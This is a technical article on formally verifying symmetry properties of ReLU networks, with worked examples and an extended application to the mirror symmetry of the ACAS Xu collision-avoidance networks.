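# Formal Verification of Symmetry Properties in Neural Networks

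## Symmetry properties of a network and what verifying them means

Formal verification of a neural network means proving, by calculation on the network's weights, that its outputs meet a stated requirement for every input in a stated range. A symmetry property is one such requirement. It specifies whether rearranging the input should rearrange the output in a corresponding way or leave it unchanged.

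Mukhopadhyay, Madhukar and Srivas (2021), in *Permutation Invariance of Deep Neural Networks with ReLUs*, motivate a verification method for such properties with two examples. In one, a network advises an aircraft which way to turn to avoid an intruder. The aircraft should turn right if the intruder is on the left and left if it is on the right, so mirroring the encounter should mirror the advice.

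The paper's other example is a contract bridge network that takes the four players' hands and decides which team can bid game, a contract high enough to earn a bonus. North and South play as partners against East and West. If North and South trade hands, they still hold the same 26 cards between them, so the answer should stay the same, though the paper acknowledges that this is only loosely true. If North trades with East, both teams hold different cards and the answer may well change. Four given hands can be distributed around the table in 24 ways. Four of these leave each team with its own cards, and the answer should stay the same. Another four give each team's cards to the other team, and the answer should then switch teams. The remaining 16 split each team's cards between the two teams, and symmetry implies nothing about them. Both examples serve only as motivation, and the networks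 in the paper's experiments mark the largest of several numbers.

### ReLU networks

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a network as a series of layers. Each layer has a weight matrix A and a bias vector b. It applies the affine map Ax + b to its input vector x, then applies an activation function to the result, though some layers, often the last, have no activation function. In a ReLU network, the activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), applied to each component separately. The components of the layers before the last are called hidden neurons.

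One of Bollig's examples has two inputs, three hidden neurons, one output and zero biases. Its output is

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2).

The input (3, 2) gives 1 + 2 − 0 = 3, and (2, 3) gives 0 + 3 − 0 = 3. ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) always equals x2, so the network computes max(x1 − x2, 0) + x2, which is the larger of the two inputs.

### Equivariance and invariance

A permutation reorders the components of a vector, for example turning (3, 2) into (2, 3). A signed permutation can also flip signs, so it can turn (3, 2) into (−2, 3). Signs matter for the aircraft because a network may receive the intruder's direction as a single angle, positive on one side and negative on the other. Mirroring the encounter then negates that angle without reordering the components.

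Let P_in be a signed permutation of the inputs and P_out a signed permutation of the outputs. A network f is equivariant under this pair if

f(P_in x) = P_out f(x)

for every input x in the range of interest. It makes no difference whether one transforms the input and then runs the network, or runs the network and then transforms the output.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues illustrate their method on a small network with this property, which compares two numbers between 0 and 1 and marks the larger. On the input (0.5, 0), the first output component is ReLU(500) − ReLU(499) = 1 and the other is 0, so the output is (1, 0). On (0, 0.5), the calculation is the same with the positions exchanged, and the output is (0, 1). Here P_in and P_out both swap the two components, but they can differ from each other. For example, the network f(x1, x2) = (ReLU(x1), ReLU(−x1)) maps (3, 2) to (3, 0) and (−3, 2)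 to (0, 3). Flipping the sign of x1 swaps the two output components, which is roughly what one would want from an aircraft network with one score for each direction of turn.

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which P_out is the identity, so the output does not change. Bollig's maximum network is invariant under the swap, since (3, 2) and (2, 3) both give 3. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) also defines invariance as equivariance with a trivial action on the outputs, and adds that invariance restricts a function more than equivariance does.

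Papers use these terms differently. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use "permutation invariance" for the general property, including cases where the output must permute, so their term corresponds to equivariance in the sense above. They also relax the equation by allowing each output component to differ from its target by up to a tolerance M.

Bollig's definitions are also stricter because they cover every permutation of the inputs, not just a chosen one. A network that predicts a candidate's votes from the ages of a group of people should be invariant under all reorderings of the group. A network that decides which medical workers need a test from their probabilities of infection should be equivariant under all reorderings, since a worker's result should not depend on their place in the list. For m people there are m! conditions (3,628,800 for ten), but exact equivariance over all inputs can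 be verified by checking only two permutations, a swap of the first two places and a cyclic shift of the whole list by one place. If equivariance holds for two permutations, it also holds for one followed by the other, and these two generate all the rest.

### Renaming hidden neurons

Neural networks have a second kind of permutation symmetry, which is easy to confuse with equivariance because papers use the same vocabulary for both. Exchanging two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, does not change the network's output. For example, the maximum network could list the neuron that computes ReLU(−x2) first and the neuron that computes ReLU(x1 − x2) last. For the input (3, 2), the hidden values would then be 0, 2, 1 instead of 1, 2, 0, but the output would still be 3 because the output weights moved with the neurons.

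In matrix form, if Q is a permutation matrix, then replacing A1 and b1 by QA1 and Qb1, and A2 by A2Qᵀ, does not change the output, because ReLU acts on every component in the same way and Qᵀ undoes Q. The h neurons of a hidden layer can therefore be ordered in h! ways, all of which give the same function. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) works with these permutations and proves that the gradient of the training loss is "permutation equivariant" under them, meaning that permuting the weights permutes the gradient. This symmetry is a property of how weights describe a network. It holds for every network, including one whose advice is badly lopsided between left and right, so it is no evidence of equivariance between inputs and outputs. Equivariance of the function has to be verified because a given network may not have it.

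### What a verifier reports

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) states the verification problem as the implication that if the input lies in a set X, then the output lies in a set Y. A verifier takes the network and the two sets, then proves the property for every point of X, refutes it, or leaves it undecided. A refutation ideally includes a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output falls outside Y.

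A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds, and complete if it always reaches a correct verdict given enough time. Liu and colleagues list termination as a separate property. All the methods in their survey are sound and terminate, but many give up completeness to run faster.

The maximum network shows how a verifier can fail to decide a true claim. Suppose the claim is that the network's output never exceeds 1.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. This is true because the maximum of two such numbers is at most 1. A fast verifier might track only a range for each neuron. It computes that ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2) each lie between 0 and 1 and that ReLU(−x2) is 0. These ranges only show that the output lies between 0 and 2, so the verifier cannot prove the claim. The upper bound is too high because separate ranges leave out how the neurons depend on one another.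 An output of 2 would need x2 = 1 and x1 = 2, and x1 cannot exceed 1. The verifier can prove the claim by splitting the problem at x2 = 0.5, since the ranges then bound the output by 1 + 0.5 in the lower half and 0.5 + 1 in the upper half.

If such a verifier reports a violation based only on its ranges, the report may be a false alarm. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe running the network on the reported inputs to see whether the violation occurs. This check takes little compute, and a violation it confirms can be trusted however crude the method that found it, but there is no comparable spot check for a proof.

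A complete verifier for ReLU networks is possible in principle. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide any property written in a logic of linear inequalities over a network's inputs and outputs, and writes permutation equivariance in that logic. The difficulty is running time. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once that choice is fixed for every neuron, the network is an affine map, which is easy to analyse. But forty neurons allow up to 2^40 combinations, about a trillion. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), complete verification is NP-complete for the most popular architectures and properties, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

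Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, a proposed standard for writing verification problems, that deployed networks usually run in finite-precision floating-point arithmetic, while solvers often treat them as functions of real numbers. Even a sound verifier's proof about the real-valued function therefore does not automatically carry over to the program, because rounding errors may push a borderline output over the limit.

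### Why testing is not enough

One could instead draw many inputs at random, transform each one and compare the outputs. This is a sensible first step because it takes little compute and any violation it finds is genuine. But it cannot cover the whole region because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the input space is effectively infinite. If violations occupy one millionth of the region, a million independent random samples still have about a 37% chance of missing them all.

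Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained a network with four inputs to mark the largest one. They then checked whether rotating the inputs by one place rotates the outputs, with a tolerance of 0.9, which is very loose for outputs that should be 0 or 1. They report that the property held on 100% of the test inputs, but both their own tool and Marabou, a general-purpose verifier, found a counterexample. A perfect test score is evidence that violations are rare under the test distribution, which may be all that some applications need, but it does not prove that there are none.

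### Why a symmetry takes two runs

Most requirements that people verify concern one run of the network at a time. For example, the requirement that the output never exceed 1.5 is refuted by a single input with an output of 1.6. Another example is the requirement that a classifier's confidence always stay above a fixed threshold, from *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024).

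Symmetry is different, and another of Bollig's examples shows how. It has the same shape as the maximum network but less tidy weights, and its output is

0.24 · ReLU(0.33x1 + 0.2x2) + 0.84 · ReLU(−0.1x1 + 1.13x2) + 0.97 · ReLU(1.03x1 − 1.03x2) + 0.07.

The network outputs 3.049 on (3, 2). This output alone is not enough to determine whether the network is invariant under the swap, since many invariant functions take the same value at (3, 2). On (2, 3), the network outputs 3.052. The two outputs differ by about 0.003, so the network is not exactly invariant, even though neither output is wrong by itself. It would pass at this pair of inputs with a tolerance of 0.01.

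A single run can refute equivariance if the transformation leaves the input unchanged. Swapping the components of (2, 2) gives (2, 2), so a network that is equivariant under swapping both inputs and outputs must give two equal output components there. An output of (1, 0) would violate the property. Such inputs form only a thin slice of the region, in this case the diagonal x1 = x2, and showing a violation anywhere else requires a pair of inputs.

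Properties of this type are called two-safety properties because two runs are enough to show a violation, while one run generally is not. They belong to the wider class of hyperproperties, which Clarkson and Schneider (2009) introduced for computer security in *Hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, so each run can be judged separately, whereas a hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs that a system can produce. Secure information flow is the standard example. Two runs with the same public input but different passwords show that a program leaks the password if their public outputs differ.

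The aircraft example appears in the literature both as a property of single runs and as a symmetry. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the safety property that the network should decide to turn right if an intruder approaches from the left. A single run can violate this property, whereas the symmetry relates the advice for an encounter to the advice for its mirror image. Neither requirement implies the other. A network that always steers towards the intruder, equally sharply on both sides, is symmetric but would cause collisions. A network that always turns away, but sharply on one side and gently on the other, satisfies Albarghouthi's property and its mirror image but fails the symmetry. A proof of equivariance therefore shows that the advice is consistent between the two sides, but does not show that it is good.

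Verifiers for properties that relate several runs of a network are less developed than those for properties of a single run. Fukuda and colleagues still describe the area as "much underexplored" compared with local robustness, which requires that small changes to one given input leave the classification unchanged. They target global robustness, which requires any two inputs that are close together to give similar outputs. Symmetry is simpler in one respect, because the second input must be P_in x, whereas in global robustness it can vary independently within a small distance of the first. A verifier that runs the network twice side by side therefore has to search only over the components of x.

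## Writing a symmetry as a precondition and a postcondition

A verifier needs a symmetry in the form of a claim about inputs and outputs. The precondition states which inputs the claim covers, and the postcondition states what must then be true of the outputs. For a network f with n inputs and m outputs, the precondition is

B1 ≤ x ≤ B2 and x' = P_in x,

where the vectors B1 and B2 hold a lower and an upper limit for each input. The postcondition is

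−M ≤ f(x') − P_out f(x) ≤ M in every component.

This definition follows Mukhopadhyay and colleagues but also allows P_in and P_out to flip signs. M is the tolerance, and M = 0 means exact equivariance.

For the small network that marks the larger of two numbers, let y = f(x) and y' = f(x'). The precondition is 0 ≤ x1, x2 ≤ 1 with x1' = x2 and x2' = x1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the postcondition is |y1' − y2| ≤ 0.1 and |y2' − y1| ≤ 0.1.

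P_out is easy to leave out by accident. In this example, the 2021 preprint by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compares y1' with y1 and y2' with y2, which checks for invariance. The network is not invariant, since swapping the inputs 0.5 and 0 changes both outputs by 1. The version published in 2022 correctly compares y1' with y2 and y2' with y1.

### From an absolute value to a search

Most solvers work with linear inequalities, and |d| ≤ M is equivalent to two of them, d ≤ M and −d ≤ M. A network with m outputs therefore needs 2m inequalities. The example has four:

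- y1' − y2 ≤ 0.1
- y2 − y1' ≤ 0.1
- y2' − y1 ≤ 0.1
- y1 − y2' ≤ 0.1

All the inequalities must hold at once, so the acceptable pairs (y, y') form a single convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. In the preprint's general recipe, the second half of the inequalities is written as −d ≤ −M, which means d ≥ M. Combined with d ≤ M, only outputs that differ by exactly M would satisfy both. The right-hand side should be +M, as in the preprint's numerical example.

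Verifiers usually look for a violation instead of proving the claim directly. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver for ReLU networks, describes its experiments this way: the solver searches for an input that violates the property, and the property holds if no such input exists. Negating "all 2m inequalities hold" gives "at least one fails". For the example, the solver looks for an x in the box, with x' = P_in x, such that

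y1' − y2 > 0.1 or y2 − y1' > 0.1 or y2' − y1 > 0.1 or y1 − y2' > 0.1.

If a solver accepts only conditions joined by "and", one can run 2m separate searches, one for each alternative. The property holds if every search finishes without finding a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes it. Irfan, Julian and colleagues split a robustness property in the same way in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. For each advisory other than the expected one, they check whether its score can be as good as or better than the expected advisory's, so a tie counts as a violation. If we likewise used ≥ in place of > here, any proof would still be valid, but a pair of outputs that differ by exactly M would be a false alarm.

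### Sign flips and normalised inputs

A negated input is a sign flip in P_in only if the network receives the physical quantity itself. Networks often receive a normalised version, (x − μ)/r, where μ is the mean of the training data and r is their range. Negating x then turns the normalised value x̂ into

(−x − μ)/r = −x̂ − 2μ/r.

This is a flip plus an offset, and the offset vanishes only if μ = 0.

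Suppose the bearings in a training set have a mean of 0.2 radians and a range of 4. A bearing of 0.6 becomes 0.1 after normalisation, and its mirror image, −0.6, becomes −0.2. Negating the normalised 0.1 would instead give −0.1, which represents a bearing of −0.2. A verifier whose precondition negates the normalised value would therefore compare an intruder at 0.6 with one at −0.2, and might report a violation even if the network is perfectly symmetric.

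Permutations run into the same trouble if the inputs that trade places have different constants. Put the ranges on the diagonal of a matrix D. The condition x' = P_in x then becomes

x̂' = D⁻¹P_in D x̂ + D⁻¹(P_in μ − μ)

for the normalised inputs. This is still a linear equation, so it costs the solver little. Alternatively, one can leave P_in alone and add the normalisation to the front of the network as an extra affine layer.

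Outputs need the same check. If all outputs share one mean and one range r, and P_out only permutes them, the mean cancels in f(x') − P_out f(x), and a tolerance of M on the original scale becomes M/r on the normalised one. With a range of 400, for example, a tolerance of 10 points becomes 0.025. If the outputs have separate constants, it is safer to convert them back to the original scale before comparing them.

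### Regions that contain their own mirror images

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state the property in two ways. Their introduction applies the limits B1 and B2 only to x, while their formal section applies them to both x and x'. The two versions agree if the region within these limits is closed under P_in, meaning that P_in x lies in the region whenever x does.

If the region is not closed, each version has a problem. Suppose the region contains bearings from 0.2 to 0.4, and P_in negates the bearing. If the precondition limits only x, then x' has a bearing between −0.4 and −0.2. That may be intended, but the precondition does not guarantee that x' lies where the network was meant to work. If the precondition limits both x and x', no input satisfies it, because a number and its negative cannot both lie between 0.2 and 0.4. A verifier would then correctly report that the property holds, whatever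 the network.

It is easy to check whether a box is closed under P_in. If P_in moves one input to another's place, the two inputs need the same limits. If it negates an input in place, that input's limits must be −b and b. A box that isn't closed can be enlarged to include its images under P_in, or shrunk to its intersection with them.

### Combining transformations

Closed regions also make it possible to derive some symmetries from others. Let P1 and P2 be two input transformations, with Q1 and Q2 as the matching output transformations. Suppose that the two properties hold with tolerances M1 and M2 on a region closed under both. Then applying P1 followed by P2 changes the output by Q1 followed by Q2, with tolerance M1 + M2. The proof takes two lines:

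f(P2P1x) − Q2Q1f(x) = [f(P2(P1x)) − Q2f(P1x)] + Q2[f(P1x) − Q1f(x)].

The first bracket is at most M2 in every component because P1x lies in the region. The second is at most M1, and Q2 cannot increase that bound because it only reorders components and flips signs.

The inverse of a transformation satisfies the symmetry property with the same tolerance M1. If z = P1⁻¹x, then f(P1⁻¹x) − Q1⁻¹f(x) equals −Q1⁻¹[f(P1z) − Q1f(z)]. The point z lies in the region because applying a signed permutation enough times returns every point to where it started, so applying P1⁻¹ is the same as applying P1 some number of times.

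Verifying a whole group of symmetries therefore requires checking only its generators, the transformations that can be combined to produce all the others. For the bridge network, two checks cover all eight rearrangements of the hands that have a known effect on the answer. The first is that swapping North's and South's hands leaves the answer unchanged, and the second is that passing every hand one seat to the left switches the teams. Swapping East's and West's hands, for example, is the same as passing every hand one seat to the left, swapping North's and South's, and passing the hands back. If both checks hold with tolerance M, the East-West swap holds with tolerance 3M.

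The output transformations must compose in the same way as the input transformations. Swapping two inputs twice restores the original input, so applying P_out twice must restore the original output. If someone paired that swap with a cyclic shift of three outputs, exact equivariance would force all three outputs to be equal, which is probably not what they meant.

Bollig's two checks for exact equivariance, one for swapping the first two entries and one for shifting the list by one place, together cover all orderings. Repeated shifts can bring any two neighbours to the front, where they can be swapped and then shifted back, and swaps of neighbours can put the list in any order.

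The shift alone is not enough, because it produces only n of the n! orderings. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x3) + ReLU(x3 − x4) + ReLU(x4 − x1).

Rotating the inputs only reorders the four terms, so f is exactly invariant under every rotation. But swapping the middle two inputs can change the output, since f(1, 2, 3, 4) = 3 and f(1, 3, 2, 4) = 4. The four-input experiment by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues checks a rotation by one place, so even a proof of that property would cover only 4 of the 24 orderings.

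With a positive tolerance, a small set of checks gives a weaker guarantee. The table shows this for ten inputs, assuming each check succeeds with tolerance M on a closed region.

| What is verified | Checks | Guaranteed tolerance for any reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Every reordering separately | 3,628,799 | M |
| Every swap of two places | 45 | 9M |
| Every swap of neighbours | 9 | 45M |

Using only the first swap and the shift gives an even looser bound. Swapping places 6 and 7 takes five shifts, a swap and five shifts back, which already gives 11M. These figures are upper limits, and the actual change may be much smaller for a particular network, but the addition rule cannot be improved in general. For example, if a network with one output gives 0, M, 2M and M on the four rotations of some input, each rotation by one place changes the output by M, and a rotation by two places can change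 it by 2M. For a symmetry that matters in practice, verifying the transformation directly is therefore better than deriving a bound from a long chain of steps.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The aircraft example resembles ACAS Xu, a real collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The original system looks up a score for each advisory in a table of more than 2 GB, too large for certified avionics. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to approximate the table.

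*Reluplex* describes the version that verifiers commonly use. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. The inputs are:

- the distance ρ to the intruder, in feet
- the bearing θ of the intruder relative to the direction in which one's own aircraft is flying, in radians
- the heading ψ of the intruder relative to the same direction, in radians
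- the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft, in feet per second

Both angles are measured counter-clockwise from −π to π, so a positive bearing means the intruder is on the left. The outputs are the scores of the five advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is selected.

Reflecting the encounter in the line along which one's own aircraft is flying gives

P_in(ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int) = (ρ, −θ, −ψ, v_own, v_int).

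Both angles have to change sign. Take an intruder on the left that is flying to the right, across one's path. Negating only its bearing would put it on the right, still flying to the right and so away from the path, which is a different encounter. With the scores in the order clear of conflict (COC), weak left (WL), weak right (WR), strong left (SL), strong right (SR), the output transformation is

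P_out(COC, WL, WR, SL, SR) = (COC, WR, WL, SR, SL).

This order has to be checked against the network file, because *Reluplex* gives two different orders. It lists the previous advisories in the order above, but it lists the outputs as clear of conflict, weak right, strong right, weak left, strong left. If the file used the second order, exchanging outputs 2 and 3 would swap a weak right turn with a strong right turn.

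Normalisation matters here because *Reluplex* states its properties in feet and radians, whereas Julian and colleagues scaled the inputs and scores to zero mean and unit range for training. The angles range from −π to π, so their mean is zero if the training points lie symmetrically, which can be checked against the constants supplied with the networks. If the mean is zero, the mirror simply changes the sign of the normalised angles too. The distance and the speeds have non-zero means, but the mirror does not change them.

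There are 45 networks because the system has two further variables. One is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which takes nine values, and the other is the previous advisory, which takes five. The mirror leaves the time unchanged, but it turns a previous left advisory into a previous right one. Write N(a, t) for the network with previous advisory a and time t, and a* for the mirror image of a. The property is

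|N(a*, t)(P_in x) − P_out N(a, t)(x)| ≤ M in every component.

If the previous advisory was clear of conflict, a* = a and the property compares a network with itself. Otherwise it compares two networks, such as the one for a previous weak left turn and the one for a previous weak right turn. It would be a mistake to require the weak-left network to be symmetric on its own. *Reluplex* reports that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so this network should favour the left, and the weak-right network should mirror that bias.

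Spelled out, the postcondition has five parts. With y for the scores from N(a, t) and y' for the scores from N(a*, t), they are:

- |y'_COC − y_COC| ≤ M
- |y'_WL − y_WR| ≤ M
- |y'_WR − y_WL| ≤ M
- |y'_SL − y_SR| ≤ M
- |y'_SR − y_SL| ≤ M

These become ten linear inequalities, and a violation of any one refutes the property.

On a closed region, 27 comparisons cover all 45 networks. Nine compare a network with itself, and 18 compare a left network with its right counterpart. The reverse comparisons are unnecessary because the mirror is its own inverse and the rule for inverses applies. For the nine self-comparisons, searching bearings from 0 to π is enough, because x' covers the other half. Comparisons between two different networks need the full range, because half the range would test the left network on only one side.

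The region could be the largest box in *Reluplex*'s list of properties, with distances from 0 to 60,760 feet, both angles over their full range, v_own from 100 to 1,200 and v_int from 0 to 1,200. This box is closed under the mirror, but it may be hard to search. *Reluplex* timed out when checking a single-run property on it, that strong turns are ruled out when vertical separation is large, and attributes the timeout to the size of the box and the particular network. An easier region to start with would be that of its property φ4, where the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, the bearing lies between −0.06 and 0.06, and the heading is 0. This region is also closed under the mirror.

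There is some reason to expect the mirror property to hold approximately. Julian and colleagues mention earlier attempts to compress the table by exploiting its "natural symmetry", presumably between left and right. If the table were exactly symmetric and every network score lay within e of it, the property would hold at the table's grid points with M = 2e. But training does not guarantee a small e everywhere. Irfan and colleagues trained similar networks for small aircraft and report a root mean squared error of 3.69 on scores with a range of 424. Because this is an average, the error at some points may be much larger.

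The standard tests do not include the mirror property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses the ten original properties from *Reluplex*, which make 186 test instances, and each property concerns a single run. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* checks the same ten after multiplying all scores by −1, so that the highest score wins. This would not affect the mirror property or its tolerance, because it changes only the sign of each difference.

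The mirror property could extend some of those results to mirrored encounters. Property φ5 requires the network for a previous clear-of-conflict advisory and zero time to advise a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, and both *Reluplex* and MathWorks verified it. If the strong right score were lower than every other score by more than 2M throughout that region, strong left would have the lowest score in the mirrored encounters, because its score could be at most M higher than the original strong right score and each competing score at most M lower than its original counterpart. The published proofs show only that strong right has the lowest score, not by how much, so this step would need a stronger version of φ5 as well as the mirror property.

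### Angles that wrap around

Bearings of π and −π both mean that the intruder is directly behind, and headings of π and −π both mean that it is flying in exactly the opposite direction. A ReLU network receives π and −π as numbers at opposite ends of the input range and may give the same encounter different scores depending on which is used.

A network can satisfy the mirror property and still give different scores for the same head-on encounter. For example, a network could have a weak left score of ψ, a weak right score of −ψ, and constant other scores. Negating ψ swaps the two scores, so the network is exactly mirror-symmetric. But the heading in a head-on encounter can be written as either π or −π, and the weak left score changes with that choice.

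Consistency at this seam is a separate property of two runs. For the heading, the precondition is that ψ = π in one run, ψ' = −π in the other, and all other inputs are equal. The postcondition is that no score differs between the runs by more than some tolerance S. This is invariance under a sign flip of ψ alone, restricted to the edge of the region. The bearing needs its own version of the property. Unlike the mirror property, both versions compare a network with itself, whatever the previous advisory was.

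When an intruder is straight ahead and flying directly towards one's own aircraft, the encounter is its own mirror image. If the previous advisory was clear of conflict, the two properties together imply that the weak left and weak right scores differ by at most M + S. If both tolerances were zero, the scores would be equal, and some rule outside the network would have to choose a side whenever a turn was best.

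The seam between −π and π also affects which encounters a region contains. Property φ5 limits the heading to values from −π to −π + 0.005, which covers intruders within 0.005 radians of head-on on one side only. A heading of π − 0.003 is also within 0.005 radians of head-on but lies outside the region. Mirroring φ5 does not add this heading for intruders on the left, because it also moves the intruder to the right. Covering left-hand intruders on both sides of head-on requires a second query, with headings from π − 0.005 to π.

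Measuring angles from 0 to 2π would only move the seam from directly behind to straight ahead, and the mirror would become θ' = 2π − θ, another flip with an offset. Irfan and colleagues avoid the problem for the bearing by giving their networks the intruder's position as coordinates, x = ρ cos θ and y = ρ sin θ, which give a point directly behind only one representation. They chose coordinates to simplify their analysis of how encounters unfold over time. With these inputs, the mirror negates y and ψ. The heading is still an angle between −π and π, so it needs the seam check.

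## Choosing the tolerance

Exact equivariance, with M = 0, is usually too strict for a trained network. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce average error on examples. This process does not make the weights that handle one side of a symmetry exactly match those that handle the other. For example, Bollig's untidy version of the maximum network misses exact invariance by about 0.003 at (3, 2), which may not matter.

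### The smallest valid tolerance

For a given network and region, there is a smallest tolerance at which the property holds. It is

M_min = the maximum of |f(P_in x)_i − (P_out f(x))_i| over every x in the region and every output component i.

The property is true for every M from M_min upwards and false for every M below it.

One can find M_min by hand for Bollig's network when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The difference between f(x1, x2) and f(x2, x1) is piecewise linear, so its largest value occurs at a corner of one of the pieces. The network outputs 1.148 on (1, 0) and 1.067 on (0, 1), and no other corner gives a larger difference, so M_min is about 0.081. That is 28 times the difference at (3, 2). If neither input is less than a tenth of the other, the difference stays below 0.003, so a few random tests could easily suggest a tolerance that is far too small.

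For larger networks, one can bracket M_min. A proof with tolerance M shows that M_min is at most M, while a counterexample shows that it is at least the difference at that input, which may be well above the tolerance tested. For example, testing Bollig's network with a tolerance of 0.05 might return (1, 0), which raises the lower limit to 0.081. Each conclusive check at the midpoint at least halves the gap between the limits, so ten such checks narrow a gap of 1 to about 0.001 or less. An inconclusive check moves neither limit. For the three-input network that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained, Marabou refuted a tolerance of 0.5 and proved 0.7, so M_min lies between them.

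### Steep networks

M_min can be large even if the weights are almost perfectly symmetric. For example, two ReLU neurons can compute the ramp clip(1000z, 0, 1) = ReLU(1000z) − ReLU(1000z − 1), which is 0 up to z = 0, rises to 1 at z = 0.001 and stays there. Shifting this ramp by 0.0005 changes its output by up to 0.5, and shifting it by 0.001 or more changes its output by up to 1.

The small network of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues that marks the larger of two numbers consists of two such ramps:

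y1 = clip(1000x1 − 1000x2, 0, 1) and y2 = clip(1000x2 − 1000x1, 0, 1).

It is exactly equivariant under the swap. Suppose training had produced 1000.5 instead of 1000 as the weight of x1 in the first ramp, a change of 0.05%. On (1, 1), the output becomes (0.5, 0) instead of (0, 0). Swapping the inputs leaves (1, 1) unchanged, so the two output components should be equal, but they differ by 0.5. No other input gives a larger difference, so M_min = 0.5.

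All the violations lie in the region where x1 and x2 differ by less than 0.001. That region covers about 0.2% of the square, so random tests can easily miss it.

### Rounding errors

Floating-point arithmetic can break exact symmetry even if the weights satisfy it perfectly. Each addition rounds its result, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 from left to right, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) has a more extreme example. With rounding downwards, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. A network that adds its three inputs from left to right is symmetric in exact arithmetic, but with this rounding, swapping the last two of the inputs 2^53, 1 and −2^53 changes its output by 1.

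Reordering components and flipping their signs cause no rounding themselves. But in a symmetric network, transforming the input typically rearranges the hidden values, so the next layer adds the same numbers in a different order and can round differently.

The order also depends on software and hardware. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that verifying a floating-point network requires knowing the order of all its operations, which programs often run in parallel. According to *TAO* (2025), which proposes a protocol for checking neural network computations, the order can even vary from run to run in deployed systems. Running the same input twice may then give different outputs, so M = 0 can fail even without a transformation.

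These errors are usually small. If a neuron adds 50 terms, each between −1 and 1, in the 32-bit format that most machine learning libraries use by default, changing the order of addition changes the sum by at most about 0.0003. But a later ramp with a slope of 1000 could increase that difference to 0.3. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce.

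A tolerance can account for rounding error if that error has a known bound. Suppose every output of the program lies within r of the exact value. A proof about the exact function with tolerance M then gives tolerance M + 2r for the program, because each of the two runs can be off by r. The bound r must cover the worst case. *TAO* accepts results within set limits for each operation, but it derives some of those limits from percentiles of measured errors, which would not be enough for a proof. In VNN-LIB 2.0, by Roy and colleagues, the query writer can permit the solver to ignore rounding by declaring the network's values as "real".

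### From scores to decisions

In many applications the scores matter only because they determine a decision. Suppose the decision is the output with the highest score, and P_out permutes the outputs without flipping signs. Let a* be the position to which P_out moves output a. For example, if a is "left", a* is "right". Let y = f(x) and y' = f(P_in x), and suppose the property holds with tolerance M.

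If y_a exceeds every other score by more than 2M, then a* wins after the transformation. For any other output b,

y'_a* ≥ y_a − M > y_b + M ≥ y'_b*.

The first and last steps use the tolerance, and the middle step uses the lead. The same argument, with the inequalities reversed, is used for property φ5 of ACAS Xu, which chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A tolerance of 10 points would therefore guarantee mirrored advice wherever the chosen advisory leads by more than 20 points.

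The factor of 2 is necessary. With M = 0.1 and scores of (0.6, 0.4), the swapped run should give (0.4, 0.6) but may give (0.5, 0.5), which is a tie.

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, no lead can exceed 1, so a tolerance of 0.5 or more cannot guarantee that the right output wins. With M = 0.7, the required lead would be 1.4. Suppose a network outputs (1, 0, 0) and should output (0, 1, 0) after a rotation of its inputs. If it outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) instead, the wrong output wins, even though the largest error in any component is 0.6, which is within the tolerance. In the experiments of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, Marabou proved only tolerances of 0.7 and 0.9 for a trained network, so those proofs don't guarantee that the right output wins.

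The 2M rule is sufficient but can be far too cautious. If the mirrored run added 100 to every score, M would have to be at least 100, although every decision would be correct. One can avoid this by bounding the change in each lead instead, requiring

|(y'_a* − y'_b*) − (y_a − y_b)| ≤ D

for every pair of outputs. A lead of more than D then guarantees the decision, and D never needs to exceed 2M. With five outputs this takes 20 linear inequalities instead of ten.

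### Inputs that the transformation leaves unchanged

Exact equivariance forces the outputs that P_out exchanges to be equal wherever P_in leaves the input unchanged, as with the input (2, 2) in the swap example. In ACAS Xu, both angles are 0 when the intruder is straight ahead and flying in the same direction as one's own aircraft. If the previous advisory was clear of conflict, weak left and weak right must then have the same score.

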